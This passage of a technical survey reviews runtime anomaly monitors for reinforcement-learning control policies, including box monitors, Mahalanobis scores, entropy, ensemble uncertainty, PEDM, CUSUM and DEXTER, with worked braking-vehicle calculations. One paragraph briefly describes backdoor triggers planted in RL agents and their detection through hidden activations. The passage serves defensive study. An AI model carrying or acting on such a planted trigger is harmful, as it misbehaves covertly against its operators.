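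For the vehicle, suppose clustering divides the recorded states by distance into 5–35 m, 35–65 m and 65–100 m. The highest speed recorded in the nearest group is about 22 m/s, so the monitor now rejects (10 m, 30 m/s). It still accepts (10 m, 20 m/s), although the vehicle needs 25 m to stop from that speed. Together, the three boxes contain slightly less than half of the doomed area in the original box.

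With 19 boxes, each 5 m wide, all the doomed states disappear, because the policy's safety margin in the recordings is as large as the width of a box. This works only because there are two inputs and a simple braking rule. A network with 39 inputs, like InnoCube's, would need vastly more boxes for the same precision and far more recorded data to fill them.

Henzinger and colleagues monitor hidden layers rather than inputs, but whether this helps depends on what the neurons compute. One neuron could compute the distance left after a full stop, d − v²/16. Its value is never below 5 in the recordings, but it is −46 in the state (10 m, 30 m/s), where the vehicle can't stop in time, so this state falls far outside the box. Another neuron could compute how far the vehicle can still travel before it has to brake, and output zero once that point has passed. It outputs zero both in that state and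 in every ordinary braking state, so a box on this neuron accepts them all. A policy could use either neuron and drive in exactly the same way, so the reward doesn't favor the more informative one during training.

Henzinger and colleagues assume that inputs of the same class produce similar values near the network's output. For a policy, the closest equivalent of a class is the action. Braking is the best action in a doomed state, but also in many safe ones, so the better the assumption holds, the harder it is to distinguish these states with the monitor.

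Judging a monitor by the network's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend for classifiers, also falls short when the network controls a vehicle. At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 30 m/s, the policy correctly brakes, but the vehicle still crashes. The mistake happened at least a second and a half earlier, when the vehicle passed the last point where it could have stopped.

The 19 narrow boxes might raise an alarm in time, because a vehicle must pass through other unfamiliar states before it reaches 10 m and 30 m/s. But the warning is short. At 30 m/s, the vehicle covers the 5 m between the last familiar state and the last point for braking in 0.17 seconds, less than two steps. A single large box would give no warning.

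The monitor can also raise a false alarm. At 35 m/s and 500 m from the obstacle, the vehicle is outside every box, yet it needs only 77 m to stop. Lin and colleagues' experiments with a pole on a cart, described earlier, showed the same pattern when unfamiliar runs kept a large safety margin. One remedy is to require a second sign of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that predicts a failure only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also unusually uncertain. This produced far fewer false alarms than accepting either sign alone and still predicted 91% of failures. However, it would still miss the doomed vehicle, whose readings look familiar and whose braking commands show little uncertainty.

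### How false alarms add up

A classifier's false-alarm rate is measured per image, but a control monitor checks every step of an episode, and one false alarm may be enough to interrupt the episode. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of normal steps and the steps are independent, a normal 500-step episode has five false alarms on average and about a 0.7% chance of having none (0.99⁵⁰⁰). To limit false alarms to 5% of these episodes, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

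Consecutive scores are rarely independent. A vehicle's state changes little in a tenth of a second, so a score that is slightly too high at one step is usually too high at the next. Averaging adds to this effect. Mittag and colleagues average their score over the last 20 steps, so consecutive averages share 19 of their 20 terms. False alarms therefore tend to come in runs. If a run lasts ten steps on average, five false alarms per episode amount to one run every two episodes. If the runs start at random times, about 39% of episodes contain at least one. In the extreme case, where the score stays constant throughout an episode, only 1% of episodes have a false alarm.

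However, correlation does not always help. Suppose a lander's scores always peak during the last five of 500 steps, because touchdown is hard to predict. The false-alarm rate per step is still 1%, but every episode now has a false alarm at touchdown. Scores drift upward during normal runs, which makes patterns like this plausible.

A designer can avoid these calculations by counting episodes directly. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitoring robots that follow written instructions, defines the false-positive rate as the probability that the alarm goes off at any point in a successful run. One way to set the threshold is to record the highest score in each normal episode and choose a value that only 5% of those scores exceed. This accounts for correlation automatically, but it needs a lot of data, because with 20 recorded episodes a single one determines the threshold.

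Repeated verdicts also help, because a lasting fault gives the monitor many chances to detect it. If the steps were independent, a detector that recognises only 5% of faulty steps would still raise an alarm within 50 steps in 92% of cases. Here, too, correlation reduces the benefit, because a detector that misses a fault at one step will probably miss it at the next. Nasvytis and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for judging each step's score separately. Their example is dust on a robot's camera lens, which distorts a whole series of images in the same way. Adding up the scores can reveal a fault that is too weak to trigger an alarm at any single step.

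### No option to abstain

A controller can't answer "do not know" as a classifier can, because even the absence of a new command has an effect. If a satellite's reaction wheels receive no new torque command, the satellite continues to turn. Haider and colleagues say that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection does not determine how the system should react, and that detection needs a suitable fallback, such as a human operator.

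The simple rule of repeating the last accepted command whenever the monitor rejects a new one can cause a crash. Suppose the braking vehicle approaches at 20 m/s and the policy switches from holding speed to braking at 30 m. If the monitor wrongly rejects the brake command, the vehicle holds its speed for another step and travels 2 m. After three wrong rejections, it is 24 m from the obstacle and can no longer stop in time. Three in a row are plausible because false alarms tend to come in runs.

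For some physical systems, stopping is a safer default. A wheeled loader can usually stop, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could park at the side of the road. But stopping takes a series of actions that depend on the sensors and brakes, which may be the parts that failed. Stopping from 30 m/s takes almost four seconds even with good brakes. An aircraft about to land can't stop in mid-air, so a trusted backup controller has to take over while there is still time.

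### What is specific to reinforcement learning

Most of these problems come from the control loop and have little to do with how the network learned. A network trained to copy a human driver also influences its own future inputs, has to send a command at every step, and faces the same problems with delayed readings, false alarms and states where failure is unavoidable. Monitoring a hand-written controller raises many of the same difficulties. Haider and colleagues note that their detector would work with any controller, because it models how the plant responds to actions and does not use the policy's internals.

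The lack of a known correct action is more specific to reinforcement learning. A network trained to imitate an expert can be checked against the expert's action in every recorded state, although experts may disagree. A reinforcement learning agent has only a reward, which may arrive many steps after the action that led to it.

Training by trial and error can also put unsafe states in the data used to build a monitor. The agent crashes many times while learning to brake, so its training data may include (10 m, 30 m/s) and similar states. Boxes built from these data would enclose states where a crash is unavoidable, however finely the designer clustered the data. To prevent this, the designer records new episodes with the finished policy and discards the unsafe ones, much like leaving out misclassified images when building a monitor for a classifier. The boxes then cover fewer states, so false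 alarms are more likely when the vehicle does something harmless but rare.

Agents trained by Q-learning provide Q-values, which classifiers lack. If the reward includes a penalty for collisions, all the Q-values at 10 m and 30 m/s should be low, even though the state lies inside the box and the policy chooses the right action. The estimates are only as good as the agent's experience of such states, but Zolfagharian and colleagues use them because they concern what happens next.

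## Classifier-style scores applied to agents

A policy that chooses among a few actions usually ends in a softmax, as an image classifier does, with one output per action instead of one per class. In *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this similarity to apply the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues to agents with few changes.

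### Actions as classes

The designer runs the trained policy, records the output f(s) of its penultimate layer in each state s, and sorts these vectors by the action that the policy chose. Nobody has to know which action was correct. For each action a, the designer fits a Gaussian distribution with mean μₐ and covariance matrix Σₐ. The score of a new state is its squared distance to the nearest distribution:

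M(s) = minₐ (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ).

The threshold comes from a statistical test. If the vectors for an action are d-dimensional and Gaussian, their squared distances from the mean follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For two dimensions, 95% of the squared distances are below 5.99. A monitor with that threshold rejects at most 5% of normal states, because the nearest distribution is never further away than the one for the state's own action.

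A 5% limit per step still allows up to 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode. The 0.01% limit derived earlier requires a threshold of 18.4, which is so far into the tail that the result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. That assumption is doubtful for the many networks whose neurons output zero for any negative input. The 2024 framework also has a distribution-free version based on conformal inference, which sets the threshold from the ranked scores of held-out normal states. The false-alarm limit then holds without the Gaussian assumption if the new state and the held-out states are interchangeable draws from the same source. A 0.01% limit requires at least 9,999 held-out states, and consecutive steps of one episode do not count as separate draws.

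A robust variant handles training data that contain outliers. Suppose nine clean values of one feature have mean 0 and variance 1.5, and a corrupted value of 10 is added. The mean rises to 1 and the variance to 11.3. The squared distance of a new value of 6 then falls from 24 to 2.2, below the 95% limit of 3.8 for a single feature. Robust estimators avoid this by computing the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data, which here excludes the 10.

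In the braking vehicle example, the covariance matrix helps the score detect a doomed state that a single large box accepted, but using the nearest distribution weakens this advantage. Take the policy that trained at up to 30 m/s and always stops with 5 m to spare, and suppose for simplicity that its two features are distance and speed. Its braking states lie along a curve on which high speeds go with long distances, and the covariance matrix captures this. If those states are evenly spread over speed, the doomed state (10 m, 30 m/s) has a squared distance of about 103 from the braking distribution. But the holding states are spread widely over distance and speed. If they evenly fill the safe region out to 100 m, the same state has a squared distance of only about 11.8 from their distribution. Because the score uses the nearest distribution, the monitor raises an alarm at the 5% threshold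 but not at the 0.01% threshold. Comparing the state only with the distribution for the action the policy chose, as the box monitor does with the predicted class, would raise an alarm at both thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues aim to detect random, adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) observations, and report that their method is effective on classical control tasks, Atari games and driving scenarios. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first version of this work, from 2021, produced the three kinds of outlier. It added Gaussian noise to observations, used the network's gradients to alter them slightly and mislead the network, or replaced a random share of an episode's observations with observations from another environment. The detector judged each observation separately. Success on such a test is little evidence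 that the detector would notice worn brakes, which leave the individual observations ordinary.

The 2024 framework still fits a separate distribution for each action, which is awkward for continuous commands. Dividing each of InnoCube's three torques into five ranges would give 125 groups. With 64 features, each group would need a covariance matrix with 2,080 distinct entries. A single Gaussian for all states would need far less data, but it would blur the differences between manoeuvres.

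### Policy entropy

The softmax score has a counterpart for agents too. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, use the entropy of the action probabilities,

H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

A policy that brakes with probability 0.99 and holds its speed with probability 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06 (with natural logarithms). If both probabilities are 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. The hypothesis is that good behaviour is mostly non-random, so training must lower the entropy in familiar states, while nothing lowers it in unfamiliar ones.

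They tested this on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. A generator produces the levels, so new ones are easy to obtain. They trained 40 policies, each on its own four levels, and kept the eight whose return settled at the maximum of 10. The detector then had to distinguish frames from the four training levels from frames of newly generated ones. For comparison, they trained three standard anomaly detectors on frames from the training levels.

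| Score | Median AUROC over eight policies |
|---|---|
| Entropy, policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| Entropy, fully trained policy | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing the frame) | 0.65 |
| SO-GAAL (adversarially trained detector) | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL (the same with several generators) | 0.65 |

The paper calls the method reliable, which is too strong for a median of 0.74. The order of the first two rows also fits poorly with the hypothesis. Entropy in familiar states fell during training, as predicted, yet the trained policy was the worse detector, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.76. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the image layers first learn general features of the scene and later focus on whatever helps the agent score. To use the better detector, a designer has to keep an almost untrained copy of the network as the monitor, and that copy's entropy doesn't measure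 how uncertain the acting policy is about which action to take.

Entropy does not reliably indicate danger in control tasks. It can be high in a familiar state where several actions are equally good, and it is close to zero in the doomed state (10 m, 30 m/s), where the policy almost always brakes. The algorithm used on CoinRun also gives a bonus for randomness during training to encourage exploration, so the entropy score partly depends on the size of that bonus.

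### Disagreement between value estimates

Agents trained by Q-learning have no action probabilities, but designers can measure the uncertainty in the agents' Q-values. Epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, is the useful kind here. It should be low for states and actions that were common in training and high for the rest. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events in the environment, and no amount of data removes it.

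*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier et al., 2019) compares two ways of estimating the uncertainty of an agent's Q-values. In a bootstrap network, ten output heads share the hidden layers but train on different random parts of the data, and the variance of their Q-values is the uncertainty. A variant adds the output of a fixed random network to the heads so that their Q-values still differ where there is no training data. A dropout network repeats the calculation several times with random neurons switched off, and the variance of the results is the uncertainty.

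The agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid to a target in the right half. The test swapped the two sides. With the bootstrap networks, uncertainty was higher on the swapped grid than on the original throughout training. With dropout, the order reversed partway through training, so no uncertainty threshold would have worked at every stage.

In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) gradually moved the start and target on the grid, and the landing pad in LunarLander, a simulated rocket landing. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of OOD samples detected). On the grid, bootstrap networks scored from 0.67 for the mildest change to 0.96 for the strongest one tested. On LunarLander they reached 0.90.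 Dropout scored from 0.02 to 0.74 on the grid and from 0.28 to 0.48 on LunarLander.

The F1 scores at the lower end of the bootstrap range are weaker than they look, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would score 0.67. With equal numbers of familiar and changed samples, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The labels contribute to the low scores. After the mildest change, about 64% of episodes begin with a start column and a target column that both occur in training, but the test labels these episodes as OOD too. A monitor that flagged only the other 36%, with no false alarms, would have an F1 of about 0.53.

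The threshold would raise too many false alarms on a physical machine. It is the average uncertainty in training plus one standard deviation. If the uncertainty values are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of ordinary steps exceed it, or about 80 steps in an episode of 500.

More encouragingly, bootstrap uncertainty rose and the agent's return fell as the changes grew, so the score tracked performance as well as novelty. Dropout uncertainty, however, dropped sharply between two settings even though the return was falling. The relation between bootstrap uncertainty and return holds for averages over whole settings, which doesn't show that the score can predict whether a particular episode will fail. It may also disappear when only the plant changes. For example, if the gently braking vehicle's brakes were worn, the ten heads' estimates would still agree because all ten heads learned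 from the same transitions, recorded before the wear.

### Boxes and activation patterns

No published work appears to test a box monitor, or the on-off patterns of Cheng and colleagues, on a policy network. The lack of classes would not prevent such a test, since *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) defines a single box over the whole training set.

The closest experiment concerns backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants during training so that a trigger in the observation makes the agent misbehave. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the policy network's activations differ measurably when the trigger is present, however well the attacker has hidden it in the scene. Small classifiers trained only on clean samples could detect the abnormal activations and prevent malicious actions "with considerable accuracy".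 Hidden layers can therefore carry a usable signal that is hard to find in the observation. However, a planted trigger must change something inside the network to change its output, while a slippery road need not change either.

*How Do You Act?* (2020) reports that when an agent swung a pole upright and balanced it, its activations followed specific paths through the episode, and leaving those paths ruined its performance. A monitor that only checks whether activations fall inside a box around all of them would ignore their order. A monitor that compared each activation with the part of the path expected at that moment might therefore do better, but that is a conjecture.

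### The objection that these are image problems in disguise

Müller and colleagues argue that most studies of this kind are ordinary anomaly detection in which reinforcement learning "merely serves as the data source". The Mahalanobis detector works on feature vectors and would work the same way if they came from photographs. Policy entropy closely resembles a standard uncertainty score for classifiers. Frames from another game differ so plainly in colour, texture and objects that an off-the-shelf vision network could probably pick them out. Müller, Illium and Linnhoff-Popien had worked on the policy-entropy study themselves, so the criticism is partly of their own work.

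The LunarLander test supports them, even though its inputs are numbers. The observation includes the pad's position. The pad's centre lay between 2 and 5 on the horizontal axis in training, and it lies between 7 and 10 in the strongest change. A rule that raises an alarm above 5 would score an F1 of 1 on these episodes, while the best ensemble scored 0.90.

Müller and colleagues extend the objection to a 2021 benchmark by Danesh and Fern, which they credit as the first step towards detecting changed dynamics. The benchmark has four kinds of anomaly: noise, sensors that drop to zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and noise that grows over time. Engineers can anticipate the first three and train the agent to tolerate them, so Müller and colleagues doubt that detecting them is always worthwhile.

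This objection goes too far for physical machines. Sensors do fail, lose their calibration and get dirty, and training for tolerance protects the agent only against roughly the faults that the engineers simulated. Even if an agent copes well with a noisy distance sensor, someone still has to replace the sensor. A check on each observation that takes little compute is therefore worth having, whatever field it came from. The objection does hold against the wider conclusion that a detector which recognises frames from another game is ready to monitor an agent. It also does not apply equally to all the early work, since *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) already proposed changing the physical parameters of the simulated systems.

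### Agents that generalise and detectors that notice

Müller and colleagues also describe a "generalisation-detection dilemma". To make an agent work in new surroundings, engineers train it to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task, for example by varying the scenery in simulation. In their example, a car whose only goal is to travel between two places on the motorway may learn to ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road, even though its operator would want to know about the fire. The risk grows if the engineers specified the goal badly, because the agent then ignores things that are irrelevant to the stated goal but relevant to the intended one.

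The dilemma is most severe for the scores in this section, because most of them use the agent's own network. Suppose the braking vehicle trains on roads where full braking gives from 5 to 8 m/s², and learns to brake early enough for the worst of them. If it never needs to tell a wet road from a dry one, its hidden layers may not represent the difference, in which case a Mahalanobis distance computed on those layers cannot detect it. The CoinRun result, where more training made the entropy score worse, fits this account, but it comes from eight policies and one game. Müller and colleagues leave open whether methods that improve generalisation harm detection.

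Müller and colleagues propose combining an agent that acts sensibly in new conditions with a separate check for whether the conditions are new. Engineers would use domain knowledge to list the variations that need no alarm. A detector with its own model of the sensors or the plant would suit this approach better than one built on the policy's features. However, it would also report more changes that the agent handles without trouble, and Müller and colleagues warn against assuming that every anomaly is dangerous.

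They set six requirements for future tests. There should be enough normal data to learn from, and the anomalies should arise from the environment itself, such as roadworkers or an unfamiliar traffic sign. The detector should not need rewards, which are often unavailable after deployment. Researchers should decide whether it trains alongside the agent or afterwards, and whether it may use the network's internals. It should make few errors and respond within a few steps. Finally, there must be a plan for what happens after an alarm. The entropy and uncertainty studies meet the requirements on data and rewards, but measure neither the delay before an alarm nor the effect of any response.

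In their formal version of the problem, a hidden context, such as the state of the road, determines how the plant responds and can change during an episode. The detector has to infer from the data whether the context is familiar. They recommend, among other approaches, learning a model of the environment and comparing its predictions with what happens. Haider, who worked on the critique, published a detector of this kind with other colleagues a year later.

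## Detectors that check how the system responds over time

Haider's detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action, then measures the prediction error. Even when worn brakes leave every reading looking normal, the next speed should differ from the prediction. Other detectors compare a sequence of recent readings with similar sequences from normal runs, which works well for faults too small to notice in a single step.

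### Predicting the next state

To build PEDM, Haider and colleagues run the finished policy for 50 normal episodes. They use 90% of the data to train five networks and keep the rest to set a threshold. Each network takes a state and an action, and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state s′. Apart from a constant, the training loss for each number is

½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²).

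A network lowers this loss by making μ accurate and matching σ² to the remaining squared errors, so σ² describes chance effects. The five networks start from different random weights and train on different resamples of the data, so their predictions should differ where data are scarce.

In operation, PEDM draws 200 samples from each network's prediction, 1,000 in all. For each sample, it computes the squared error against the actual next state, averaged over the state variables. The anomaly score is the smallest of these 1,000 errors, so one close sample is enough for a transition to count as normal. Using the mean, median or maximum error instead gave worse results.

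Suppose the vehicle brakes at 20 m/s and all five networks predict a next speed of 19.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The highest of 1,000 samples is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 19.265 m/s. In a normal step, the measured speed lies among the samples and the smallest error is close to zero. With worn brakes, the speed falls only to 19.4 m/s, so the nearest sample is 0.135 m/s away and the score, counting speed alone, is about 0.018. If sensor noise raised the standard deviation to 0.07 m/s, the samples would reach 19.43 m/s, so the fault would be hard to detect in one step.

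This calculation has to use the action the policy commanded. If a stuck actuator repeats an old action and the detector receives that action, the prediction will be correct and the detector will miss the fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore give the detectors in OOD-RL-Bench only the commanded action, which is also what an ordinary log would contain.

An alternative score for PEDM is the disagreement among its samples, similar to the disagreement among Q-values that the bootstrap networks in the previous section used. This worked much worse, with an AUROC of 0.49 instead of 0.96 on one task. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states. Such mistakes produce little disagreement, but they show up when the prediction is compared with what happened.

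### Tests on simulated robots

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), running on two legs (HalfCheetah), and using a robot arm to push an object (Pusher) or reach a target (Reacher). They changed the mass of the body, scaled the action, shifted it, added noise to it, or applied an outside force. Minor disturbances changed values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%. Each disturbance began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode. They ran 100 episodes for each type of disturbance. The table gives the AUROC for severe disturbances.

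| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbour with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Recurrent network with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
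| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

PEDM's advantage was largest on CartPole, where the policy lost only 2% of its reward and kept the system in familiar states. Adding actions to the nearest-neighbour detector, so that it could compare whole transitions, therefore helped most on CartPole. On HalfCheetah, the states themselves became unusual, and the nearest-neighbour detector did as well as PEDM.

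Under minor disturbances, PEDM had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. This does little harm, since the policies lost at most 1% of their reward. But the Gaussian detector scored far below chance, with 0.27 on CartPole and 0.23 on Pusher. In both tasks, the robot quickly moves from its starting position to a stable one and stays there for the rest of the episode. The start-up states are rare in the data, so a density detector gives them high anomaly scores. They also come before most of the disturbances, so they are labeled normal in the test. The detector therefore ranks normal start-up steps above disturbed steps in the stable phase, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

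This is the reverse of the drift problem described earlier, because scores that fall during a normal run make a detector look worse than it is. Comparing scores at matched times would probably have put the Gaussian detector near 0.5 for minor disturbances. It might also have narrowed PEDM's lead on CartPole, where Haider and colleagues say the start-up phase reduced the other detectors' performance under severe disturbances too.

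### Using memory and looking further ahead

Two years before PEDM, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) used five recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, to predict each sensor reading from the previous readings, without the actions. Each network produces eight sample predictions, and the anomaly score is the average absolute distance between the samples and the actual reading.

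When Danesh and Fern replaced the detector's memory cells with a fixed window of past readings, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm, and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant, a four-legged robot.

The networks can also forecast 10 or 20 steps ahead by feeding their own predictions back in. In the experiments, these longer forecasts considerably improved the detection of slow sensor drift. Suppose the error in the vehicle's speed sensor grows by 0.01 m/s at each step. A one-step forecast starts from a reading that already contains the accumulated error, so it differs from the new reading by only 0.01 m/s, while a forecast made 20 steps earlier differs by 0.2 m/s. However, longer forecasts made it harder to detect a sensor that suddenly dropped to zero. They also add to the delay, because a 20-step forecast can be checked only after 20 steps.

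PEDM predicts one step ahead and has the same difficulty. On Danesh and Fern's benchmark, it detected plain sensor noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC for sensor drift was only 0.57 on CartPole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues note that this drift reduced the policies' reward only slightly, which makes the missed detections less serious, but only while the drift is small.

Besides the sensor faults that Müller and colleagues criticise, the benchmark includes wind from either side, changed gravity and altered body parts. The recurrent detector's AUROC for these changes in dynamics was between 0.78 and 0.87, compared with at least 0.98 for sensor faults in six of the seven environments. The changes that were harder to detect also tended to do more harm. In LunarLander, the average return fell from 214 to between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 with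 changed dynamics. The detector may have done worse on changed dynamics partly because it does not receive the agent's action as an input. In Haider and colleagues' own tests with severe disturbances, the recurrent detector scored only 0.42 to 0.67, although they could not reproduce its published results.

The alarms came quickly, on average three to seven steps after the fault began, but 7% to 17% of normal steps also set them off. In the CartPole sensor-fault tests, the average delay was five steps and the false-alarm rate was 17%. If false alarms came independently at that rate, one would occur about every six steps on average, even without a fault. Danesh and Fern call for false-alarm rates that are orders of magnitude lower.

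### What a conformal guarantee covers

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee a detection rate in advance. They train five conditional variational autoencoders. Given the present state, each one compresses the next state into a short random code and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction should be poor when the transition is unlike those in training. The action is not a separate input because the policy determines it from the present state.

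Prashant and colleagues then record the reconstruction errors of all N models over M normal steps and sort the M × N values from lowest to highest. For a chosen δ, the threshold is the value at position δMN. The detector raises an alarm if all N errors for a transition are at or above the threshold. They state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, and their account of conformal prediction assumes that the calibration set is large and representative.

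The calibration data contain no faults, however, so they can determine only how often errors on *normal* transitions exceed the threshold. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is at the 5th percentile, and a single model's error exceeds it on about 95% of normal transitions. The model will also catch at least 95% of abnormal transitions if their errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, but only because it rejects almost every transition.

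Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed true-positive rate brings a high false-positive rate. To reduce false positives, they use an ensemble that flags a transition only when all five models reject it, which is less likely to happen to a normal transition than rejection by one model. This rule also lets more faults through. If each model misses 5% of abnormal transitions and the misses do not overlap, the ensemble misses 25%, so the guaranteed true-positive rate for five models is 75%.

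The assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce larger errors can also fail. An autoencoder receives the next state as an input, and Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. For example, if worn brakes result in a speed of 19.4 m/s instead of the usual 19.2 m/s, the autoencoder might reproduce the higher speed just as accurately.

The method detected altered physics or perturbed actions better than PEDM, with an AUROC of 0.76 versus 0.65 on LunarLander and 0.75 versus 0.69 on CartPole. These figures do not test the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on δ. Both methods' scores are also far below the 0.96 that PEDM achieved on CartPole in its own tests. One likely reason is that Prashant and colleagues drew the altered values at random from ranges that include the training value, so some of the altered environments were nearly normal.

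### Adding up small errors

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detection, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a classic way to add up scores over time, which can reveal the weak but lasting faults mentioned earlier. In the form that Mittag and colleagues give,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the error at step t, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance, called the slack. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. In normal operation, the slack pulls the sum down and the maximum keeps it from going below zero. After a lasting change larger than k, the sum climbs.

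Suppose the errors in the vehicle's predicted speed have a normal average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in suitable units. A fault raises the average to 1. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the first eight steps after the fault might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error eₜ | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Sum Sₜ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

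The alarm comes at step 8, although no single error reaches 2. About 2% of normal errors exceed that level. For independent, normally distributed errors, these settings give an average delay of about 8 steps and a false alarm about every 340 normal steps, or 34 seconds at ten steps a second. Doubling h to 8 doubles the delay to about 16 steps but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer, about one every half hour. False alarms would be more frequent if errors stayed high for several steps in a row, as they do for a moving vehicle.

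A CUSUM detector's usefulness depends on the error it sums. On LunarLander, Mittag and colleagues' CUSUM detector had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance, whereas PEDM had the highest average, 0.874. A similar detector in their later tests sums the raw state's deviations from its overall average. A lander's height and speed deviate from their averages in every normal landing, so this sum grows even when there is no fault.

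### DEXTER and noise that persists

Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER to detect disturbances that are related from one step to the next, like the dust on a camera lens mentioned earlier. Their tests generate such noise with

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is a fresh random number and φ might be 0.95. At φ = 0, each value is independent of the last. At 0.95, a high value usually leads to another high value. A second version links each value to the one two steps before. The policy trains with independent noise, and at a random point in the test episode the noise becomes correlated. Its strength is meant to stay the same, so the detector has to notice a change in pattern.

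A one-step predictor can easily miss this. It has already learned to account for noise of that strength, and its predictions may even improve when successive readings have nearly the same error. PEDM raises an alarm only when prediction errors are too large.

DEXTER takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes several hundred statistics from them, such as peaks, medians, autocorrelations and frequency components. For each variable, an isolation forest turns the statistics into an anomaly score. The forest consists of trees that split the data at random points, and an unusual example tends to end up alone after a few splits. DEXTER then averages the scores across the variables, without using the agent's actions.

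The simplest test used only the noise, with no physical system behind it. PEDM's AUROC was about 0.5, and DEXTER's was 0.89 for one-step correlation and 0.83 for two-step. When the noise affected the sensor readings of three control tasks, DEXTER did better than PEDM in 17 of 18 settings. DEXTER was less reliable when the noise entered the state and so changed the dynamics. On Reacher, DEXTER's AUROC for one-step correlation was only 0.51 to 0.56.

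When the dynamics change severely, PEDM instead outperforms DEXTER. On CartPole with Haider and colleagues' disturbances, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER 0.55 to 0.71. With a CUSUM rule added to both, PEDM took one to three steps to raise an alarm, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

They also report that DEXTER is better for minor disturbances, but this claim is less convincing. Its AUROC for minor disturbances was between 0.71 and 0.76 in all ten tests, and in nine of them it was higher than for the severe version of the same disturbance. If the detector were responding to the disturbance, a 1% change should be harder to detect than a severe one. The test compares steps before and after the onset within the same episode, so a score that rises with time regardless of the disturbance could produce this pattern.

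### Two statistics instead of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but replaced its 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each of the others. The constants s and σ set the scale, and the designer tunes σ on separate episodes.

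With correlated noise in the sensor readings, DEEDEE had an average AUROC of 0.86 over 12 settings, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER. It did better in six settings, tied in one and did worse in five. With noise in the state, it did better in 10 of 12, including all six on Reacher. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring correlation directly. A short calculation suggests that both of its statistics measure correlation indirectly. Independent errors largely cancel when averaged, so the mean of ten has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single error. With φ = 0.95 and the same overall strength, the errors in a window tend to have the same sign, and the factor rises to 0.92. The second statistic changes too, because neighbouring values are now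 similar. The expected value of d falls from 18 to about 4, in units of the noise variance. On a real machine, the state also moves during the window, which makes the difference smaller.

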